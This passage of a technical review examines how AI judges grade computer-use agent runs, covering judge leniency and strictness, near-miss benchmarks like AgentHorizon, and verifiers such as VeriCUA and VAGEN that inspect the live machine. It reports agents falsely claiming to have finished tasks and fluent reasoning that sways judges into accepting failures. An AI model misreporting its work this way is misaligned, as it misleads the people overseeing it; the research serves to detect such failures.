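Varying the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 made no consistent difference either, moving each judge's accuracy by two or three points. On web tasks, removing the text lowered accuracy by several times the average drop of 7.2 points, because the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed earlier.

A judge's verdict can flip even when its input stays the same, so flip rates need a baseline. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same input with some randomness in its answers, 6–9% of the verdicts flipped. Changing the screenshots flipped no more verdicts than this, while removing the text flipped far more.

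The researchers conclude that judges are lenient because their verdicts depend much more on the text than on the screenshots. A judge that relies on the agent's account will accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. In one example, the task required the command `git status`. The agent said it had finished, and the judge accepted the run, although the command never appeared in the terminal.

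The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. It compared the effect of changing which screenshots were used with the effect of removing all the text. A fairer comparison would also have tested the effect of removing all the screenshots.

Most of the loss in accuracy also came from removing the actions, which record what the agent did. Its reasoning mattered much less. The two published figures make it possible to estimate how many verdicts changed in each direction. If $a$ is the share of verdicts that went from right to wrong and $b$ the share that went from wrong to right, then removing the reasoning gives

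$$a + b = 11.6, \qquad a - b = 1.8$$

so $a$ is about 6.7% and $b$ about 4.9%. Without the agent's reasoning, judges corrected about 5% of their verdicts and spoiled about 7%, and some of these changes were probably noise. The reasoning misled judges on some runs, but it helped them slightly more often. If it were the main cause of their errors, removing it should have made them more accurate.

### How much the agent's own account matters

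Other experiments confirm that an agent's reasoning can mislead a judge. *Vanguard* (2026) describes a web agent in which a small model drafts each action and a judge decides whether to use it or ask a larger model. When the judge saw the screen, the history and the proposed action, the agent got 66.6% of the steps right. When the judge also saw the small model's reasoning, the agent got only 62.5% right, because a fluent justification made wrong actions more convincing. Removing the screenshot did slightly less harm, lowering accuracy from 66.6% to 63.1%. This judge assessed single steps, whereas a judge of a whole run has much more evidence to weigh against the reasoning. For whole runs, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the style of an agent's written reasoning can by itself raise the success rate a judge reports.

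But judges are also lenient when they can't read the agent's reasoning. Andrade and colleagues withheld it from all their judges, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 45% of the failed runs. Self-grounded verification cut this to 24%, even though the judge saw the same information about each run.

Those judges still saw some of the agent's words, because their record of actions included the agent's last one, which could contain an answer or a closing statement. In the red blanket run, the agent ended by saying that it had added the least expensive red blanket to the cart, and the judge quoted this. In another run, an agent had to find the location given in an online listing and answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)". The judge approved the answer and wrote that it came from the listing's product page, which the agent had never opened. The answer happened to be correct, so the approval didn't count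 as an error, but the judge had no evidence for it.

A closing claim may therefore explain some of the leniency that Andrade and colleagues measured, but probably not all of it, because some judges seem to answer "success" by default. In *AgentHorizon*, Qwen 3.6 27B labeled 98.9% of recordings successful when it judged them without seeing the instruction.

Sun and colleagues also found that, on the hard cases in *OSReward*, judges were better at spotting faulty plans than misread screens or misplaced clicks. A bad plan is usually visible in the agent's text, but a judge can find a misread screen only by looking at the screenshot. In one failed run, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The result was zero although the source data were not, and a judge had to look at the cells to see the problem. Better vision would help with such cases even if judges ignored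 everything the agent said.

### Asking more judges

Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much. This suggests that the judges often make the same mistakes, since a vote would remove most mistakes that they made independently.

The judges tended to make mistakes on the same runs. The average kappa between pairs of top judges was about 0.71. For two judges that are each 89% accurate, that level of agreement implies that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about a third of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 11%. Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduces this overlap, since the average kappa was 0.73 within model families and 0.71 between them.

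Sun and colleagues also calculated that the pool would be 99% accurate if someone could always pick a judge that was right. They take this as a sign that the correct verdict is almost always available somewhere in the pool. But the measure leaves out the hard part, which is knowing which judge to believe on a particular run, and a high score on it is easy to reach. On a yes-or-no question, one judge that always accepts and another that always rejects would together score 100%. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successes and GPT-5.2 rejected 92.2% of the failures, so those two alone would score at least 95%.

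More reasoning made little difference to strong judges. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.4 points when moved to its highest thinking setting, and GPT-5.5 gained 1.4 points between its medium and highest settings. Extended thinking improved the small Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points.

### Judges that are too strict

Four of the 27 judges in *OSReward* rejected successful runs at a higher rate than they accepted failed ones. GPT-5.2 was the strictest. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 19% of the successes and accepted 13% of the failures, and the figures for GPT-5.4 mini were similar. GPT-5 was close to balanced, at 13% and 12%, although it had been lenient in the tests by Andrade and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts, runs and reference labels, so leniency isn't a fixed property of a model.

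Some newer judges were stricter still in a test without screenshots. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested them on 292 runs from *AgentRewardBench*, 32% of which had succeeded. The judges read the goal, the actions, a shortened version of the agent's reasoning and the text of the final page. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 (run with and without reasoning) accepted only 35–65% of the successful runs. Their precision was between 77% and 89%, so they accepted at most about 9% of the failed runs.

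These judges were strict even though they had the agent's reasoning and no images to check it against, so reading the agent's account doesn't by itself seem to make a judge lenient. They may have been strict because they lacked evidence, since the text of a page often isn't enough to tell whether a task is complete.

The labels may also make the judges look stricter than they are. If the stricter reading that Rosset and colleagues obtained for 30 of this collection's labeled successes held for all of them, a perfect judge would appear to accept only 73%. That could explain much of the shortfall for a judge that accepts 65%, but not for one that accepts 35%. Many of the failures in this collection are also easy to spot, which helps keep the number of wrong acceptances low.

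One judge in the same test, Kev-4B, was lenient. This small model, which returns a probability without writing any text, accepted 88% of the successes with a precision of 65%. Its cut-off explains much of the difference from the other judges. Subramanian compared the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Kev-4B scored 0.887, about the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.874) but below Claude Opus 5.5 (0.933). When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's cut-off until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, it accepted only 29% of the successes.

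A developer can make a lenient judge strict by moving its cut-off, but this won't help it tell successes from failures. On the hard cases in *OSReward*, GPT-5.2 rejected most runs and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly all of them, both largely regardless of whether the agent had done the task.

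## Tests with near-miss tasks and long recordings

Almost any judge notices when an agent gets stuck in a loop, but some agents fail by competently finishing a slightly different task from the one the user set. Lù and colleagues built *AgentHorizon* to test judges on these near misses. They had people record successful work rather than waiting for agents to fail, then paired each recording with a closely related instruction that it does not satisfy.

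### Building failures by swapping instructions

Professional annotators wrote instructions in pairs that differed in a requirement that mattered, and recorded themselves carrying out both. In one pair, instruction A asks for a logo with a triangular accent, but recording B, made for the other instruction, shows someone drawing a pentagon. Each pair gives four combinations:

| | Recording A | Recording B |
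|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | Success | Failure |
| Instruction B | Failure | Success |

A judge that only checks whether the work looks finished will accept all four. The recordings contain only screenshots and a log of actions, with no written reasoning or closing claim.

The 425 pairs produced 850 recordings and 1,700 combinations. Reviewers dropped 327 of the 850 matched combinations because of concerns they could not resolve, and kept all 850 swapped ones. This left 1,373 items, with 523 successes and 850 failures. The median item has 121 steps and the longest has 358. Most involve two desktop applications. The work took about 6,080 hours, or seven hours per recording.

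Reviewers removed 327 recordings from the successes, but those recordings still make up 38% of the failures. The work in them may not have satisfied its own instruction either, so a judge could reject it for a flaw unrelated to the swap.

### Three types of mismatch

| Type | What went wrong | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | The recording does not achieve the main goal | 273 |
| Bad side effect | It achieves the goal but adds an unrequested action that causes harm, cost or risk | 232 |
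| Misunderstanding | It follows a plausible but wrong reading of the instruction, without outside harm | 339 |

The other six failures have no assigned type.

The pentagon recording contains a critical mistake and takes 115 steps in the drawing program Inkscape and the image editor GIMP. The annotator draws the wrong shape, then recolours and exports the logo as instructed. A judge that checks the colours and the exported file but not the shape will miss the mistake.

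A side-effect case uses the task board Trello and the workplace chat service Slack. In the recording, the agent completes the requested project work but also posts, without being asked, to #all-staff, a channel for the whole organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording and GPT-5.5 rejected it. To catch the fault, a judge has to check where the agent sent the message as well as whether it sent one.

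### Accepting valid work and rejecting mismatches

The team set aside 162 items for developing judges and divided the other 1,211 by difficulty. The table shows results for several of the 11 models on the 528 harder items. Single-pass judges received the whole recording in one request. Judges with tools worked as coding agents, searching the action log and opening the screenshots they chose.

| Judge | Valid work accepted, with tools | Mismatches rejected, with tools | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Valid work accepted, single pass | Mismatches rejected, single pass | Balanced accuracy, single pass |
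|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | – | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4% | 71.1% | 69.2% | 85.9% | 47.2% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% | 63.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% |

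With this many items, chance could move a score by 3 or 4 points, so the order of the top three judges with tools is uncertain. Scores can fall below 50% because a missing or unreadable answer counts as wrong.

Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make opposite errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools and Qwen 3.6 27B in a single pass both scored close to 77.7%, but Gemini rejected 34% of the valid recordings and accepted 10% of the mismatches, while Qwen rejected 6% and accepted 39%.

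GPT-5.5 was much stricter here than on real agent runs. It rejected 28% of the successes with tools and 44% in a single pass, compared with 8% in *OSReward*. One possible reason is that these recordings contain no statement from an agent that the task is done. However, GPT-5.5 was also strict in a test without swapped instructions. *SeekJudge* (2026) tested it with the same tool software, Codex, on 278 runs chosen because the screenshots left the outcome unclear. GPT-5.5 accepted 70% of the successes, while a human expert accepted 84%.

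An earlier test with mismatched instructions also found that the judges were strict. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 looked at a successful recording and wrote a plausible instruction that the recording did not satisfy. The judges saw up to 100 screenshots and no action log. On human recordings from Ubuntu, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 37% of the valid work and GPT-5.2 accepted 59%. The published precision figures imply that they accepted about 8% and 11% of the mismatches, respectively. On agent runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83% of the successes and GPT-5.2 accepted 79%, but those runs covered only ten tasks.

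Having a model write the wrong instructions takes less work than making two recordings. But if GPT-5.2's instructions differ in style from the original ones, a judge trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the agent's work. *AgentHorizon* avoids this problem because people wrote both instructions, and each appears in both a valid and a mismatched combination.

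### When tools help

Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12.3 points and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7.2. Of the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested with and without tools, four did better with them and four did worse.

With tools, six of the eight models rejected more mismatches, but five of those six also rejected more valid work. Only GPT-5.5 made fewer errors of both kinds. A judge that can examine individual screenshots closely is probably more likely to find a fault, but it may also miss the screenshot that shows a required step was done. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 30.

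The two Gemma 4 models were the exceptions, and rejected far fewer mismatches with tools. Access to the screenshots didn't help them because they opened only about one per recording, the minimum the prompt asked for.

Judges with and without tools also differed in how they accessed the screenshots. Single-pass judges received screenshots reduced to 512 × 332 pixels, and for some models, including Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team merged four screenshots into one image. Judges with tools could open the image files themselves. The software connecting a model to its tools also affected scores. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% with Codex and 70.4% with OpenCode, but only 51.2% with OpenHands.

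A more prescriptive procedure seems to make tools more reliable. In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model inspects the recording, writes a list of requirements, then searches for evidence for and against each one. It makes up to three such searches and marks a requirement as met only if every completed search finds support. The agent's claims can guide a search but can't satisfy a requirement. If the evidence doesn't show whether the task succeeded, the system uses a single-pass verdict made beforehand.

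With the same small Gemini model, this procedure was 87.2% accurate on *OSReward*, compared with 82.2% for a single-pass judge. On the hard subset of 284 cases, it was 70.4% accurate, compared with 57.4% for the single-pass judge. That works out to about 51 more runs judged correctly overall, 37 of them in the hard subset, so the procedure made little difference on the rest. Giving a single-pass judge more of the final screenshots also helped on the hard cases, but less.

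### What happens without the instruction

Lù and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see which ones a judge needs. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B had an acceptance rate of 98.9%, which shows that the mismatched recordings looked as complete as the matched ones. A judge therefore could not find the failures by looking for unfinished work.

Further tests on 524 items show where the evidence lies:

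| What the judge read | Valid work accepted | Mismatches rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and final screenshot | 41% | 57% | 49.1% |
| Instruction and action log, no screenshots | 82% | 34% | 57.7% |

Judges did no better than guessing from the final screenshot alone, and only slightly better from the action log alone. On *OSReward*, judges relied heavily on the text, but they also had the agent's reasoning, and the failures included many unfinished tasks.

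*AgentHorizon* tests only how well a judge attends to the exact request. It doesn't measure how well a judge handles the loops, crashes, stalls and gradual drift of real agents, so its error rates can't predict how many of these failures a judge would accept.

The team also didn't measure how often independent reviewers agree, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-5.5's 80.9%. Reviewers might disagree about some recordings. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a recording that was labelled valid, while GPT-5.5 accepted it. Claude's stated reason was that a copy of some code was in the program's default folder instead of the one named in the instruction. If Claude was right about the folder, a strict reviewer could reasonably have failed the recording too.

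### Who decides which items are hard

The team divided the items by difficulty using three open models with tools: Qwen 3.5 122B, Inkling and Kimi K2.7 Code. Each model judged every item eight times, for a total of 24 verdicts per item. Items with at most 18 verdicts matching their label went into the harder subset, and the other 683 went into the easier subset.

Critical mistakes make up a smaller share of mismatches in the harder subset than in the easier one (16%, compared with 43%), and side effects make up a larger share (36%, compared with 22%). Side effects were also the hardest type to name. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and named the type correctly for only 24% of side effects (about 56 of 232), and no other judge with tools exceeded 12%. But GPT-5.5 accepted only 30 mismatches of any type in the harder subset, so it must have rejected at least 77 of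 the 107 side effects there. It evidently detected a fault in many cases but named the wrong type.

Because the three models used tools, the harder subset may contain many items that are difficult mainly for open models with tools. This could exaggerate Qwen 3.6 27B's loss, which was 7.2 points on the harder subset and 2.4 on the easier one. GPT-5.5's gain was large on both, at 12.3 and 8.2 points.

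As a check, the team defined the harder subset with each of the three models alone. The resulting rankings of the judges had correlations of 0.963 to 0.975, so the choice of model barely affected how the judges ranked, though it could still affect their scores.

Selecting items on which models disagree with the labels also selects items whose labels are wrong. If 3% of the labels on the 1,211 items were wrong and all of those items fell into the harder subset, about 7% of the subset's labels would be wrong, and a judge that made no mistakes would lose several points.

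### Are long runs harder to judge?

Length doesn't explain why some *AgentHorizon* items are harder than others. The median recording has 122 steps in the harder subset and 118 in the easier one.

Comparisons of short and long agent runs point in different directions. WebJudge became less accurate on long e-commerce runs, while Andrade and colleagues found that judges caught more of the failures among long runs:

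| Benchmark | Steps | Failures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 1–10 | 41% | 71% |
| OSWorld | 11–20 | 49% | 59% |
| OSWorld | 21–30 | 63% | 67% |
| OSWorld | More than 30 | 89% | 89% |
| VisualWebArena | 1–5 | 40% | 68% |
| VisualWebArena | 6–19 | 46% | 61% |
| VisualWebArena | More than 20 | 65% | 65% |

On VisualWebArena, judges also accepted a smaller share of the successful runs in the longest group (64%) than in the shortest (91%), although the 64% comes from only about 34 verdicts. Andrade and colleagues warn that strong agents on long tasks could be harder to judge, but their data can't settle this because most long runs came from agents that were visibly failing. Sun and colleagues likewise found that failed runs in *OSReward* were much longer than successful ones.

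A better test keeps the evidence fixed and changes only the amount of other material. *SeekJudge* did this by always including the decisive screenshot and adding others from the same run. The more screenshots the model received in one request, the worse it read the decisive one, so extra length can cause errors even when the judge has all the evidence it needs.

Long recordings can also exceed the number of tokens, the units of text and image data, that a model accepts at once. At 52 screenshots, the largest request from CUAJudge, a checklist-based judge, was about 80,000 tokens. By extrapolation, it would reach 128,000 tokens at about 90 screenshots, and the median *AgentHorizon* recording has more steps than that. SeekJudge, which first searches for relevant screenshots and then examines them, needed about 12,000 tokens at 52 screenshots. *StainFlow* (2026) ran one all-screenshot judge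 with a limit of 81,920 tokens and cut the beginning of longer runs to fit, which risked removing evidence of an early wrong choice.

Tests on agents that call software tools through text also suggest that judges are less accurate on longer runs. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges were 4 to 13 points less accurate at labelling individual steps and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the better of two runs, some of which the team had turned into near misses with small edits. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. However, no single run was longer than 30,000 tokens, so only the few longest pairs could have exceeded 32,000, and the size of the drop is uncertain.

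## What screenshots cannot show, and judges that inspect the machine

Reading a recording more carefully helps only if the recording contains the evidence. Cui and colleagues describe an agent that had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. It opened the notification panel, where the switch was off, and tried to click it. The next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success, which no screenshot could confirm or refute. A judge with access to the machine reopened the panel and found the switch still off.

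### Missing evidence and overlooked evidence

Several kinds of fact can stay out of a recording altogether:

| Fact | What the screenshots may show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the program saved an edit | The edited text in an open window | The file on disk |
| What an exported file contains | An export window that closes normally | The exported file |
| What an app stored | A form that disappears after a click | The app's database |
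| Whether a background operation failed | No warning | A log, or the missing result |
| Content off screen | One tab, or the top of a list | The other tabs, or the rest of the list |
| A change after the last frame | A download in progress | The machine's present state |

A judge can't recover these facts by examining the screenshots more closely, but it can catch faults that the screenshots show. In one recording that Sun, Yu and colleagues used to test VeriCUA, a preview frame showed text at the top of an image instead of in the centre. The judges they compared it with all accepted the run because the export had finished. In another, a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent chose, and two of the three judges missed it.

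Some evidence is in the recording but not in the screenshots. In one shopping task, the final screenshot showed cheap shoes, but the recorded accessibility tree listed prices above the user's limit. Saving the tree made that fault detectable.

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, expresses the limit mathematically. Let $S$ be what is visible on the screen, and suppose that success depends on something hidden. For any judge that reads only this screenshot,

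$$P(\text{accept and failed} \mid S) = P(\text{accept} \mid S) \times P(\text{failed} \mid S)$$

Suppose 100 runs end on the same screen, but in 20 of them the program never saved the file. A judge that sees only this screen and accepts 90% of the runs will, on average, accept 90% of the unsaved ones too. Its false-positive rate on the unsaved runs therefore equals its recall on the successful ones, however accurately it reads the screen.

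This argument covers a single screenshot. Earlier frames and the action log can add evidence, such as a keystroke that normally saves the file. Even without proof, a judge can be right most of the time if such runs nearly always succeed, but because the state is hidden, it can't tell which ones failed.

In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 321 desktop runs and sorted them by the evidence a judge needed to score them. In 192 runs, the judge had to inspect an output file, such as a document or image, and in 89 it had to check a hidden setting or application state. A judge could typically assess only the other 40 (12%) from the interface. The team chose tasks to stress hidden evidence, so the share that can be judged from the interface would probably be higher in ordinary use.

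Inspecting the machine after a run can also miss evidence. *SCOUT* (2026) gives the example of a form submission that is no longer visible once the agent has moved to another page. Its judge, which assesses both completion and safety, has access to the earlier screenshots as well as the finished environment.

### How VeriCUA checks a finished task

VeriCUA, developed at Google and the University of Hong Kong, can work from a recording or on the live machine. On the machine, it starts after the agent has stopped and proceeds in five steps:

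1. It inspects the context. On a phone, this means finding the installed apps, the relevant folders and the structure of the databases. An instruction to save a note doesn't say where the app keeps its notes.
2. It writes a rubric of hard requirements, which the run must meet to succeed, and soft ones, which are additional checks. The instruction has to justify every hard requirement. A folder that the judge discovers is only a place to look, so saving the note elsewhere doesn't fail the run unless the user named a location.
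3. It chooses checks for each requirement. GUI checks read the current screen or its structure, while code checks read files, databases and settings. Where possible, it plans two checks in different places.
4. It separates attested evidence, which is an observation of the result, from asserted evidence, which records what the agent intended or claimed. A database query is attested. The agent's closing message is only asserted, so, as on recordings, it can't satisfy a requirement.
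5. It marks each requirement met, unmet or unknown. One attested reading of stored data is enough for "met", while "unmet" takes two separate readings that contradict the requirement. The run succeeds if every hard requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, the judge abstains.

The first two steps reverse the Universal Verifier's order, so the criteria could shift to match what the agent did. VeriCUA uses this order to get information about how the app works, and relies on the rule about hard requirements to limit the risk. Sun, Yu and colleagues don't report comparing the two orders.

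The judge also can't cite evidence it never collected, because the program compares each finding with a list of the checks it ran and rejects any finding that cites a check not on the list. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to individual claims. If a judge claims that a budgeting app has stored a house-fund goal of $20,000, it must cite the value's location, and a program compares the claimed value with the content there. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model receives only the claim and the cited content, not the judge's reasoning.

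### Three clips and a playback queue

In one of VeriCUA's phone tests, the user asked for one video. The agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. A judge that read the final screenshot accepted the run, and so did a checking script written by a model. VeriCUA checked the phone's media store, found the three clips and rejected the run, because its rubric instructions treat "take one video" as exactly one new video. The system records the contents of the app's storage before the agent starts so that it can tell new files from old ones.

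In the playback-queue case, the agent queued media in the order the user asked for, but both of the other judges wrongly rejected the run. VeriCUA read the queue from the app's playback database and accepted the run. Access to hidden state can therefore correct wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances.

### Comparison with a screenshot judge and a generated script

Sun, Yu and colleagues tested all three judges on phone tasks from AndroidWorld, desktop tasks from OSWorld and scientific software tasks from ScienceBoard. Every judge used Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' scripts supplied the reference verdicts. The table counts VeriCUA's abstentions as failures.

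| Benchmark | Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | False-positive rate | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Single-pass judge | 78.4% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 82.4% | 84.8% | 16.9% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 87.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Single-pass judge | 73.4% | 75.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 75.9% | 78.1% | 25.9% | 100% |
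| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 71.3% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Single-pass judge | 71.6% | 60.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 76.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 86.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA accepted far fewer failures on all three benchmarks. On OSWorld, it also accepted fewer real successes, 114 of 160, compared with 120 for the single-pass judge and 125 for the script.

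The single-pass judge is a weak comparison because it was given only the final screenshot and answered in one word. Some of VeriCUA's advantage may come from gathering more evidence of any kind rather than from reading hidden state. The AndroidWorld result is also based on few runs. The published precision and recall figures imply 33 successes and 41 failures. VeriCUA wrongly accepted 3 of the failures, the single-pass judge 6 and the script 8. These counts give slightly different false-positive rates from the published ones.

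Errors in OSWorld's scripts make VeriCUA look worse than it is. Sun, Yu and colleagues attribute about 18 of its 28 apparent false acceptances on OSWorld to these errors. They don't give a corrected figure for the other two judges, which probably accepted some of the same runs.

VeriCUA's results with and without code checks give clearer evidence that stored data matters. Without the checks, it decided only 45% of the AndroidWorld runs and accepted 57.6% of the successful runs. With them, it decided 82% and accepted 87.9%, without any additional false acceptances. Every additional correct decision depended on a file or on data stored by an app.

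### Checking scripts written by models

The generated script in this comparison is like a programmatic checker, but written by a model. The model received the instruction and a general description of the device, wrote one script for the task and ran it once with full access. On all three benchmarks, this was more accurate than reading the final screenshot. In one set of phone tests, it used about 16,000 tokens per run, compared with 39,000 for VeriCUA.

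Its weakness was finding where an unfamiliar program stores its data. On ScienceBoard, the scripts sometimes queried the wrong place, and they rarely rejected an agent's false claim to have finished. A model also writes VeriCUA's checks, but it plans them after inspecting the machine and can choose another check if the first is inconclusive.

*OpenComputer* (2026) does most of this work per application. An AI agent writes a Python module for each program, with commands that report its documents, preferences, history and other stored state. The agent then tests the module against the real program, which could catch a query to the wrong location before anyone relies on it. Many tasks can share one module. The verdict can still be wrong when the module reads the state correctly, because a person or model has to decide which values satisfy the instruction.

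### What abstaining costs

VeriCUA left 18% to 30% of the runs undecided. Its verdicts on the rest were correct 95.1% of the time on AndroidWorld, 88.7% on OSWorld and 91.6% on ScienceBoard.

We can estimate from the OSWorld figures that VeriCUA abstained on about 79 of the 361 runs, and that about 42 of those 79 had succeeded. It wrongly judged only about 4 successful runs to be failures. Almost all of its lost recall therefore came from abstentions, and a person could recover many of those successes by reviewing the runs.

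Abstention also becomes more likely as a task gains requirements, because one unsettled requirement can leave the whole run undecided. If a judge settles each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it settles all of them on 77% of tasks with five requirements and 60% of tasks with ten. Sun, Yu and colleagues found that VeriCUA's recall falls as the number of hard requirements rises.

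A judge that never accepts a run has a false-positive rate of zero. Abrich tested a system that supervises an agent during a task, checks records after it saves them, and asks a person when it can't confirm the result. On 52 runs of hospital administration tasks, the share in which the agent wrongly reported success fell from 61.5% to 1.9%. But the system referred 45 of the runs to a person, including 17 of the 23 that the agent had completed correctly. It also referred all 12 tasks in a clinical set.

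Some judges treat missing evidence as failure instead. The judge built by Shi, Wu and colleagues marks a condition as satisfied only if it finds explicit evidence, and passes the run if more than 80% of the conditions are satisfied. With five conditions, a run has to satisfy all of them. With six, it can miss one and still pass at 83%, even though the user might not consider the task done.

### VeriCUA on recordings

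On one set of WebArena recordings, VeriCUA settled 33% of the runs from evidence with screenshots alone and 75% with accessibility trees added, so it fell back on its single-pass verdict less often. Its accuracy was 80.0% both times, which means the trees gave more verdicts a documented basis without making them more accurate overall.

VeriCUA was more accurate than the three other judges that Sun, Yu and colleagues ran on recordings. It beat the best of them by 1.4 points on WebArena, 3.1 on AndroidWorld and 2.9 on OSWorld.

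VeriCUA's five-point gain on *OSReward* depends heavily on the baseline, a single-pass judge that received only the last three screenshots. With *OSReward*'s own prompt and the last five screenshots, the same Gemini model reached 87.0% accuracy, nearly matching VeriCUA's 87.2%. Its balanced accuracy was higher (88.2% versus 86.3%). On the hard cases, which are mostly failures, VeriCUA's lead is 13 points in accuracy but only 3 in balanced accuracy, so much of the accuracy lead probably came from rejecting more runs.

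This procedure can also use many tokens. VeriCUA used about 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per *OSReward* recording, while the three other judges together used about 35,000. On the live phones, it needed about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds. The tasks differed, but reading one database entry can take fewer tokens than searching dozens of screenshots for signs of the same fact.

### An interactive verifier that starts with the recording

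Cui and colleagues designed their verifier, VAGEN, to use the machine only when the recording isn't enough. It begins with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, from which another model has removed the agent's plans. If these are enough to judge the result, it stops. Otherwise it opens earlier screenshots that look relevant. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or uses the mouse and keyboard to inspect the machine.

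The table compares it with two other judges on the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent's 361 desktop runs, using the corrected human labels. All three judges also used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In ProRe, an earlier interactive judge, one model proposes checks without seeing the recording or the machine, and another carries them out. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Success recall | False-positive rate |
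|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.5% | about 24% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 90.0% | 90.8% | about 19% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 94.0% | 95.2% | about 11% |

VAGEN accepted fewer failures and more successes than the judge that worked only from the recording. The gain was smaller on AndroidWorld, where VAGEN was 93.1% accurate, the recording judge 87.9%, and ProRe 91.4%.

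Cui and colleagues then removed VAGEN's tools in turn and compared its verdicts with the benchmark's scripts:

| Version | Agreement with scripts |
|---|---|
| All tools | 83.1% |
| No commands or Python code | 82.0% |
| No access to earlier screenshots | 80.5% |
| No mouse or keyboard | 79.4% |
| No access to the live machine | 78.5% |

Without live access, VAGEN did no better than a judge that read the recording in one pass. Using the mouse and keyboard mattered more for VAGEN than running commands, whereas code checks were essential to VeriCUA. This is probably because VeriCUA's GUI tools only look at the current screen. VAGEN can open a menu to find a switch, while VeriCUA has to read the setting from storage.

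### Other tests of live access

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with and without live access. They used 104 recorded runs of office tasks and replayed the agents' actions to rebuild the final state. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and success recall.

| Judge | PowerPoint | Word | Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, recording only | 45% | 48% | 64% |
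| GPT-5 mini, live access | 76% | 72% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recording only | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, live access | 83% | 79% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, recording only | 76% | 72% | 74% |

GPT-5 mini with live access to the machine matched or beat the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro working from recordings. Office tasks suit judges with live access because the decisive detail is often in a document that remains on the machine. The Word results come from only 24 runs, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

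Shi, Wu and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy for their judge on the 321 desktop runs. The judge generates completion conditions from the instruction and the first and last screenshots, then checks them using system commands, document-reading tools, and the GUI.

Access to the machine doesn't help if the judge looks in the wrong place. *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another system called VeriCUA, in which a small trained judge decides what to check and a separate model operates the computer. In one task, the agent had to disable the Presenter Console in a slideshow program. The trained judge named the menu that held the setting, and the other model found it in two steps. When an untrained judge named only the condition to check, the search failed after nine steps.

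On OSWorld, this trained judge agreed with the scripts on 74.1% of runs without inspecting the machine and 82.0% with up to two rounds of inspection. Most of the gain came from the first round. Prompted GPT-5.4, a much larger model, reached 81.9% with the same inspection tools, so the trained judge had almost no advantage on desktops, but it led by 13.5 points on phones.

### When the judge has no access

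A judge working from a stored recording can't check a file that wasn't saved with it. Researchers sometimes recreate the machine's state by repeating the agent's actions, but timing, pop-ups or a changed website can produce a different result. Shi, Wu and colleagues replayed 327 runs three times and dropped 6 whose final states varied. Wang, Lu and colleagues kept only runs that gave the same outcome in six repetitions. Excluding inconsistent runs makes their comparisons fairer, but leaves out the runs for which replay is least reliable.

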